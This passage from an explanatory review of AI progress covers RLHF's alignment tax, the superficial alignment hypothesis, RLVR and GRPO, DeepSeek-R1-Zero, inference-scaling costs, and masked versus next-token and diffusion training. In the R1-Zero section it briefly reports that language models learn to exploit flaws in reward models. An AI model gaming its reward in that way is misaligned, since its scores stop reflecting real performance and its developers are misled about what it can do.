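| RTE (does a passage support a conclusion?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain RLHF made the model worse on most of these tests, an effect that OpenAI called the "alignment tax". OpenAI then tried alternating reinforcement learning with more next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training data, using eight pretraining examples for every answer that the reward model scored. This recovered most of the losses without making contractors like the answers less, and OpenAI used it for the final InstructGPT. In tests on the smallest model, keeping the model closer to its starting point by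 raising β to 100 times its usual value did not recover the losses.

This pattern fits the elicitation account. People's preferences shifted greatly, while scores stayed about the same on tests where the prompt already showed GPT-3 what to do. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69%. With a prompt that also told the model to decline unless it was certain, the share rose only from 24% to 32%, so even this gain depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

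OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a more direct comparison. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the same model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Some of the large percentage changes came from only a few answers. The fall from 90% to 77% in microeconomics was a difference of four answers out of 30, and the rise from 20% to 32% on a mathematics competition was three out of 25. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that the base model did 3 to 5% better than the released one on 14 sets of medical questions.

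These results are strong evidence that RLHF added little knowledge or exam skill to GPT-4. They can't show whether it made the model better at working out what a person wants, because the prompts included a similar exam with explained answers, which showed the base model exactly what to do. OpenAI also left out the essay questions, because its way of asking them would probably have favoured the model that could follow instructions, which is the ability RLHF was most likely to have improved.

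### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues at Meta named the sceptical position and ran its best-known experiment. Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They chose 1,000 prompts with good answers, mostly from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, and fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them without reinforcement learning.

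Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF 65% of the time. These models had different base models, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training. A comparison with Alpaca 65B isolates that effect, because both models started from the same LLaMA model. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA. Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they had to choose the final version by inspecting its output.

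LIMA shows that a small amount of SFT can improve a model a lot, but it does not rule out further gains from more training. GPT-4 still won most comparisons that had a winner. The prompts were also mostly everyday requests, such as advice or writing, where style matters a lot. Mathematics or programming would have been a harder test.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared models token by token instead. They had Meta's Llama-2-chat, which had received both SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave its base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly greetings, connecting words and safety warnings, and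 the two models differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a prompt with instructions and three carefully styled examples, without changing the models' parameters. With strong base models, the answers matched or beat those of fine-tuned versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat.

The token count understates the change because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had already steered in the right direction. In a 500-token answer, 7.8% is 39 tokens, and a few early ones can determine the rest. The frequently changed tokens included "However" and "cannot", which can reverse an answer's content as well as alter its style. The prompting experiment is better evidence because the base model had to write the whole answer itself.

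### Newer tests of the hypothesis

Later work has moved from conversation to tasks with right answers and has tried to define "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a change as superficial if retraining only the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, can reproduce it. Such changes alone made a base model's answers safe and inoffensive, but on school mathematics and TruthfulQA the model still did clearly worse than the fully trained one.

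Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the choice of the last layer is arbitrary. They instead measure how much information a base model needs before it can do a task. They define a task's *complexity* at a chosen score as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

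Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many and kept the shortest they found. The true minimum lengths may therefore be smaller. Each program gave the model a prompt, a set of training examples or extra parameters. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples with arithmetic coding, using the model itself.

Without any adaptation, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. The ability was clearly there after pretraining, and the low initial scores were mostly a failure to bring it out. An untrained copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 1.1% at best,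 compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

In these experiments, post-training made good performance much easier to reach, as the hypothesis predicts. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to get its best mathematics score, while post-trained models gained little from programs larger than about a kilobyte. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. This counts against the strict form of the hypothesis, although post-training had included practice material for the same benchmark.

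These results don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 went through several post-training steps. Most comparisons between a base model and its finished version have the same problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) acknowledges it in its own test of Meta's models, where the finished versions also differ in instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting, and Meta does not release the versions in between. A gain or loss after post-training may therefore have nothing to do with RLHF.

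### Following an intention as an ability

A defender of human feedback can accept all these results and still reject the word "superficial". Almost every practical task requires working out what someone wants from a short, ambiguous request, including what they left unsaid. This is an ability in its own right, and a person who knows a great deal but lacks it is not a capable assistant. Benchmarks that put worked examples in the prompt don't test this ability, because the examples already show what is wanted.

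This ability also seems to be general. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it had generalised the idea of following instructions. Their evidence is a few hand-picked examples, and the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, these results would be hard to explain if the model had only learned a set of answer formats.

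The measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly support the reply. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 needed roughly 3 megabytes of added information to reach its best score on following instructions, about five times the 0.6 megabytes it needed for school mathematics. But 3 megabytes is tiny beside the terabytes of pretraining text. Most of what a model needs to follow an instruction, such as understanding the request and knowing how to carry it out, also comes from pretraining.

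The reply makes human feedback a good explanation for the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when models became useful to people who knew nothing about prompting. It doesn't explain why progress has been faster since 2024, because RLHF was already in use well before then. Strong reasoning doesn't seem to depend on human feedback either, since R1-Zero learned to reason without training on human preferences.

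## The case that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks drives recent gains

A third view credits most of the progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which programs check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. R1-Zero learned to reason this way. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) limits performance because a model that copies human solutions cannot find better ones. RLVR rewards only the result, so the model can reach it in its own way.

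### How RLVR works

The training repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. The attempts differ because each token is a random pick from the model's probabilities.
2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests.
3. The training software compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at that problem. The result is the attempt's *advantage*, which is positive if the attempt did better than average and negative if it did worse.
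4. The software adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), calculates the advantage A of an attempt with reward r as

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are correct. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero. Rare successes get more weight than common ones:

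| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When the attempts in a group are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group about solving the problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of that size has an 81% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the computing power spent on that problem is wasted. RLVR therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

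The signal is also crude. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution makes its wrong turns more probable along with its good steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gives finer feedback. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt, and it favours tokens that lead to a better outcome than the critic predicted. But the critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and the final reward is hard to predict when the model may later revise what it has written.

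Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs at the data company Scale AI. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, because its critic reduces noise. Larger batches also reduce noise, so GRPO caught up as they grew. In mathematics, at 1,024 attempts per update, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that relied lightly on the critic and overtook the version that relied on it heavily. For agents carrying out long command-line tasks, GRPO caught up by 2,048 attempts. The results are so close that the choice of algorithm can hardly explain much of the progress since 2024. Lambert puts more weight on the training problems, since the learning signal comes mostly from how developers build and select them.

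### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, using a prompt with instructions to reason before answering. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for separating the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself, and it avoided reward models for these tasks because it had found that a language model learns to exploit their flaws. The run took 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total.

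On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (DeepSeek had first reported 71.0% in January 2025.) Taking the model's most common answer to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

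The reward did not depend on length, but R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer. By the end, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 updates. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may explain part of the late rise in "wait".

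Scores in Guo and colleagues' paper and supplement show where the gains were. DeepSeek built its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and its finished reasoning model, R1, from the same base model. It trained V3 with SFT and a more conventional use of reinforcement learning, and R1 with RLVR plus SFT and human-preference rewards.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
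| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

RLVR gave R1-Zero its largest gains in mathematics, programming puzzles and science. The model gained almost nothing in software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because the tests took too long to run. It was also much worse than V3 at following instructions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

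Comparing two versions of R1 from different points in its training isolates the effect better, because they differ by only one round of reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning tasks. That round raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. The IF-Eval score barely changed (71.7% to 72.0%), and the score on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

The model could have seen the answers to the 2024 AIME, because the base model's training text runs to July 2024, several months after the exam. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or solution, but it acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a better test because it took place after the cut-off. V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1-Zero scored 88.1%, so leaked answers can't explain most of the gain.

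A second worry is that R1-Zero's reasoning came partly from the text its base model was trained on. According to Guo and colleagues' supplement, that text included a great deal of worked reasoning, and some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek itself says that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. There is a separate dispute about how much RLVR creates abilities and how much it brings out existing ones.

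### Reasoning without a model to copy

Microsoft designed its first large reasoning model to avoid learning from other models' output. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, added no text generated by language models, and tried to filter out any that came in from the web. The model had seen no reasoning traces from other models when reinforcement learning began. The trained model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard software engineering benchmark, and was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests.

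This is better evidence than R1-Zero that a model can learn long-form reasoning from checked results without imitating another model's reasoning. Pretraining may still have mattered a lot, because Microsoft's mid-training put extra weight on science, mathematics and code, and human-written textbooks and papers contain many worked solutions.

Microsoft also reports that scores kept rising log-linearly over thousands of updates, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If going from 100 updates to 1,000 added 20 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 would add about another 20. The next tenfold increase is cheap for a developer that has used little reinforcement learning so far, but hard to afford once training is already expensive.

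### Spending and progress at the frontier

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was cheap compared with training its base model. R1-Zero took 101,000 processor-hours, and the whole R1 project took 147,000, worth about $294,000 at rental prices. The base model had taken 2.66 million processor-hours. Since reinforcement learning on this scale could raise scores by tens of points at little extra cost, it was an obvious place to spend more.

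Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. The American company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors for under four weeks, according to Lambert, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of them for another four weeks. Beam made more than 100 million attempts, roughly 19 times as many as R1-Zero. For Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning took about four times as many processor-hours as pretraining. Processor-hours exaggerate the shift somewhat, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses processors less efficiently. Its share of the arithmetic is therefore smaller than its share of the hours.

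Frontier progress sped up over the same period. Epoch AI found that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise faster around April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster around October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI also tested eight kinds of curve on data held back from the fit. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of its four measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

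By contrast, progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five submissions, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. This fits the case for RLVR, since a general improvement from pretraining should have shown up on WeirdML too. But the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a modest change in pace could have gone unnoticed.

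OpenAI's releases around the turn of 2025 also support this view. The reasoning model o1 scored 142 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data. GPT-4.5, released two months later, was the company's largest pretrained model up to then but not a reasoning model, and it scored 137. The 90% intervals for the two scores do not overlap. For OpenAI at that time, training a model to reason evidently improved performance more than a much larger pretraining run did.

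The argument is that adding RLVR to a fixed base model produces large gains, that progress sped up when developers adopted it, and that the speed-up is clearest on the kinds of task it trains models on. Its weakest step is generalizing from individual models to all frontier models. Developers have published direct before-and-after figures for R1 and a few other models, but for Claude, GPT and Gemini the argument relies on the timing of the gains, and pretraining was improving at the same time.

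### Longer and more expensive answers

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so some of their gains come from using more computing power on each question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate this effect from improvement in the model itself. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point.

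Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended this line down to the length of the older model's answers. At that length, the gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain from better reasoning with the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement over the older model comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
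|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens and so cost about 30 times as much. That cost recurs with every long answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

These figures come from one pair of models. They are also compatible with the main claim that reinforcement learning drives recent gains, because Ord accepts that it taught the model to use long answers productively. Telling a model to write 30 times as much does not help if it only repeats itself. The gain from longer answers is therefore also a gain from reinforcement learning, but it requires more computation each time the model is used.

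In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord also argues that reinforcement learning itself scales poorly, using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. Using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning.

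Such increases were practical only while reinforcement learning used very little computing power. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total computing power for training by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers could make perhaps one or two more large increases that added little to the total.

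Progress has not slowed since then. The record ECI score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, compared with an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Beam and Inkling 2 Small show that some developers kept increasing reinforcement learning well past the point of equality. This counts against the forecast, but not necessarily against the scaling estimate behind it, because much of the gain in 2026 may have come from better pretraining.

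A third argument is about the cost of AI agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a chart from METR to divide the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, versus $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities, where OpenAI's o3 came to $350 per hour on 90-minute tasks. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord suspects that unsustainable spending drives part of METR's trend. He warns that the OpenAI prices were estimates and may be several times too high.

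Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) objects that the cost per task can rise either because agents use more compute for the same work or because they take on larger tasks. If an agent costs $4 on a task that takes an engineer one hour, and its successor costs $8 on a task that takes two, the cost has doubled only because the task is larger. Both agents cost about 3% as much as the engineer. Progress depends on unsustainable spending only if the cost rises relative to that of a person doing the same work.

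Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then compared the models' costs with human costs in METR's data. For each model, it used the tasks the model had completed that were about as long as its time horizon. The model typically cost around 3% as much as a human, and this percentage showed no upward trend from older to newer models. Redwood Research also recalculated the time horizons with a limit on spending. The horizon doubled about every three months, both without a limit and with one as low as 1/32 of the human cost.

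The two analyses differ so much because they calculate hourly cost differently. Ord divides the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. But some of that budget pays for tasks much longer than the horizon, since successes on those tasks also raise the horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its typical success on a task of that length cost $1.29. Redwood Research's figures have the opposite bias, because a model is more likely to succeed on tasks that happen to be cheap, so the 3% is too low as an average for all work. This bias matters less for the trend, and the ratio still did not rise with newer models when Redwood Research included failed attempts.

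Redwood Research has the better case on whether rising costs explain the growth in time horizons. Its result is compatible with Ord's first finding, which concerns a single step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model on fixed exam questions. That step made each answer much more expensive. The extra cost may be temporary, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, because smaller models can later learn from a frontier model's reasoning and reach the same ability for less.

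## Whether predicting masked words or next words makes the difference

All three explanations start from a base model that learned by predicting the next token. BERT learned by predicting masked words instead, and BERT-type models never became general-purpose assistants. The reason could be the training objective, or it could be that BERT-type models stayed small. If it is the objective, next-token prediction deserves part of the credit that the first explanation gives to pretraining as a whole. The objective may explain why next-token models got so far, but it can't explain why progress sped up in 2024, because mainstream models predicted the next token both before and after.

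### How BERT learned

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted a network that could use the text on both sides of a word. Ordinary prediction doesn't work for such a network when it has many layers, because information about a word reaches its own position through its neighbours, and the network can copy the answer. They therefore hid the words the network had to predict.

A program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, when "hairy" is picked in "my dog is hairy", the sentence usually becomes "my dog is ___", sometimes becomes "my dog is apple", and sometimes stays as it is. The network has to predict the original token in every case. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three treatments because the mask symbol never appears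 in the text the model later receives. The exact mixture hardly mattered after fine-tuning. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with every chosen token masked.

The loss is the same as in next-token prediction but is averaged over only the chosen positions. The other 85% of the tokens serve as context. BERT was also trained to tell whether two passages had been next to each other in the source.

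The following sentence has 20 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one: "The river froze overnight, so the ferry stayed in port and the islanders had to wait for supplies." Next-token prediction gets 19 predictions from it. The model predicts "river" from "The", then "froze" from "The river", and so on up to the full stop. Masked language modelling gets three, which is 15% of 20. Suppose that the program picks "froze", "ferry" and "wait", masks the first two and replaces the third with a random word:

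"The river ___ overnight, so the ___ stayed in port and the islanders had to purple for supplies."

The masked model has more evidence for each of its three predictions. Hundreds of words could follow "The river", but few besides "froze" and "flooded" fit the rest of the sentence. However, the masked model needs more than six passes over the sentence, with different tokens hidden each time, to make as many predictions as the next-token model makes in one.

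Devlin and colleagues also trained a left-to-right model on the same data. After fine-tuning, the masked model did better on all five tasks they compared. The gap was small in judging whether one sentence follows from another (83.9% against 82.1%) and large on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage (87.9 against 77.8). However, the left-to-right model still processed text in one direction during fine-tuning, so it had to predict whether a word began the answer without using the words after it. Adding a small two-way network on top raised its SQuAD score to 84.9. Much of the SQuAD gap therefore came from one-way processing at test time rather than from what the models learned in pretraining.

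### Hidden spans, prefixes and mixtures

Several objectives lie between masked-word and next-word prediction. During training, Google's T5 receives text with short runs of tokens removed, three tokens long on average, and writes out the missing runs in order. A *prefix* model reads the first part of a passage in both directions and then predicts the rest one token at a time. UL2, also from Google, trains one model on a mixture of short gaps, long gaps and continuations.

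These objectives differ in how much of the same text a model learns from. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of 626 tokens. Models learned from all of the tokens with next-token prediction, from half on average with the prefix objective, and from 18% with T5's objective.

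### Why general-purpose models predict the next token

A next-token model gets a signal from every token, and it can also generate text without a length fixed in advance. BERT produces exactly as many tokens as it receives, so using it to write an answer would require choosing the number of blanks first. A next-token model also needs no new parts for a new task, because a description of the task is just more text to continue, whereas BERT needed an extra output layer and a set of labelled examples for each task.

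Next-token prediction also takes little computation when the model generates text. The network's intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the program can store these results and reuse them as new tokens are added. In a model that reads in both directions, a new token can change the results for every other position. To write a 100-token answer to a 900-token prompt, a model with stored results processes 999 tokens in total. Without them, it processes 900 tokens, then 901, and so on up to 999, for a total of 94,950, or about 95 times as many. This saving has become more important because reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer.

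Learning a task from examples in the prompt may not depend on next-token prediction. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised model that trains on many tasks, each with N examples. The model predicts each answer from the earlier examples under next-token prediction, and from the other N − 1 examples under masking. They prove upper limits on the error that shrink at the same rate for both objectives. In experiments on learning functions from examples, a masked model did about as well as one built like GPT-2. But models with similar upper limits can still perform differently, and the theory leaves out token order. The result makes it plausible that a masked model could learn from prompts, but BERT may not have been able to do so to any useful degree.

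### A large comparison from 2022

Wang, Roberts and colleagues compared six combinations of architecture and objective for *zero-shot* use, in which a model attempts a task from a prompt alone. They trained each model on 168 billion tokens of web text, using about the same computing power. The single-network models had 4.8 billion parameters, while those with one network for reading and another for writing, like T5, had 11 billion.

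Straight after pretraining, the next-token model scored highest on one collection of tasks, averaging 44.2%, compared with 43.5% for a single-network prefix model, 39.9% for a two-network prefix model and 32.9% for random guessing. On a second collection, no model did clearly better than chance. The comparison excluded the masked models because they could not yet respond usefully to a prompt.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on many tasks written as prompts, an early form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This reversed the ranking, and the two-network model trained to predict hidden spans now did best. Masked training also helped when it followed next-token prediction. After fine-tuning, a model trained on 168 billion tokens with next-token prediction and then 51 billion with masking did better than one trained on 219 billion tokens with next-token prediction alone.

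These results are only limited evidence that developers settled on the worse objective, even though every general-purpose model is now fine-tuned. Most of the tasks offered a short list of possible answers, as the high scores for random guessing show. Wang and colleagues warned that their best fine-tuned model might be unsuitable for open-ended writing, which is most of what people now ask general-purpose models to do. The scores were also low, so small differences between the tested models are weak evidence about much stronger ones.

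### A controlled comparison of small models

The most careful test of the two objectives is *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (July 2025), for which Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The masked models were trained with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens hidden. Unlike in the BERT experiment, all models used context from both directions during fine-tuning, whichever objective they had trained on. The researchers did more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs, which reduced the effect of chance.

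The table gives average scores after fine-tuning, with the best of the four masking rates in each case:

| Task | Masked, 210M | Next-token, 210M | Masked, 1B | Next-token, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 85.1 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling words (such as names) | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 51.7 | 39.3 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieving relevant documents | 77.0 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 78.7 |

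Masked models matched or beat next-token models in every comparison, and their lead in classification grew with model size. The comparison slightly favors masking because it takes the best of four masked models against a single next-token model. The gap in finding answers depends heavily on one of three datasets, ReCoRD, where the next-token models scored close to zero. Without ReCoRD, the gap at 1 billion parameters falls from 26 points to 13. No single masking rate was best for every task and size.

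Next-token prediction improved models faster at first. After 2,000 of the 42,000 training steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 47.8 on retrieval, and the masked one scored 30.6. The masked model took the lead in classification only after about 10,000 steps. This is consistent with next-token prediction making more predictions per sentence, which lets a model learn more from each early pass.

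Combining the two methods gave the best results. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split 42,000 training steps between them in different ways. With 10,000 steps of next-token prediction followed by 32,000 of masking, the model scored 87.9 in classification and 67.8 in finding answers. Masking alone scored 87.0 and 62.8, and next-token prediction alone scored 83.6 and 42.1. Because next-token prediction comes first, a developer can also add masked training to an existing next-token model. After 22,000 extra steps of masking, a finished next-token model overtook a masked model with the same extra training in classification (88.4 against 87.5) and came within about a point of it in finding answers.

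The next-token models in the table had never used the text to the right of a word before fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps. In the second experiment, much of their disadvantage disappeared once they had enough practice at reading in both directions, so it probably reflected a lack of practice more than a lack of knowledge of the language. None of the tests required a model to write, so the study is strong evidence about tools for search and classification but can't show which objective makes a better assistant.

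### Diffusion models

Masking has since returned in models that can generate text. A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of mask symbols and fills them in over several passes. In each pass, it predicts all the hidden tokens, keeps a few of the predictions, usually the most confident ones, and predicts the rest again in the next pass with more context.

Training needs one main change from BERT, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*. BERT always had about 85% of the text to work from, so it never learned to write from nothing. A masked diffusion model trains with a masking rate t that varies at random between 0 and 1. Its loss is

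average over t of [ (1/t) × sum over the masked tokens of −ln(probability of the original token) ].

Dividing by t makes up for the tokens the model didn't have to predict. In the 20-token sentence, a rate of 0.15 hides three tokens on average, and dividing the sum of their losses by 0.15 scales that sum up to all 20. The result is an upper bound on the negative log-probability the model gives the whole text, so researchers can compare diffusion models with next-token models by loss or perplexity.

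The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. A next-token model needs one pass for every token, but a diffusion model can fill in several at once, and some write thousands of tokens per second. However, tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together. If "she sells" and "they sell" are both likely, the model can produce "she sell". Plain masked diffusion also can't correct a token after filling it in, so developers let the model mask some tokens again. Google's Gemma Diffusion uses random tokens instead of masks, much as BERT did for a tenth of the tokens selected for prediction, and can revise any token at any time.

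Most large diffusion models now generate text one block at a time, from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. This lets them reuse stored results for finished blocks and generate text of any length.

The main drawback is the cost of training. A widely cited 2025 study found that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computing power as a next-token model to reach the same perplexity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters to check this figure:

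| Diffusion model | Computing power relative to next-token prediction |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored the old way | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored exactly | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, separate reading and writing networks | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, same design | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, same design | 3.0 times |

The old scoring method averages over random orders of filling in tokens, which the models never use in practice. The exact method uses the order in which the model would fill them in, so the fall from 17.8 to 12.8 comes from correcting an unfair measurement. The later gains are real, but a block of one token would be next-token prediction, so much of the improvement comes from moving back towards left-to-right order. This suggests left-to-right order is a good fit for language.

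Developers can avoid most of the training a diffusion model needs by converting an existing next-token model into one. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 in *PreDiff-LM*. Their medium-sized model reached a perplexity below 50 in 8,000 steps, compared with about 350,000 steps for an earlier diffusion model trained from scratch. Its final perplexity was 28.7, much worse than the 18.9 of a next-token GPT-2 given the same extra training. The gap narrowed from 14.1 points for the smallest model to 2.0 for the largest model with a matching control, which had about 780 million parameters. Larger models had lower perplexities overall, which explains part of the narrowing, but the gap also shrank relative to those perplexities.

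By late 2026, diffusion models had reached a substantial size. Kuleshov and colleagues list three families with public parameters:

| Family | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 to 100 billion | From scratch (8-billion model); a next-token model (100-billion model) |
| Gemma Diffusion (Google) | 26 billion | Google's Gemma, a next-token model |
| Nemotron Diffusion (NVIDIA) | 3 to 35 billion | Mistral and Nemotron next-token models |

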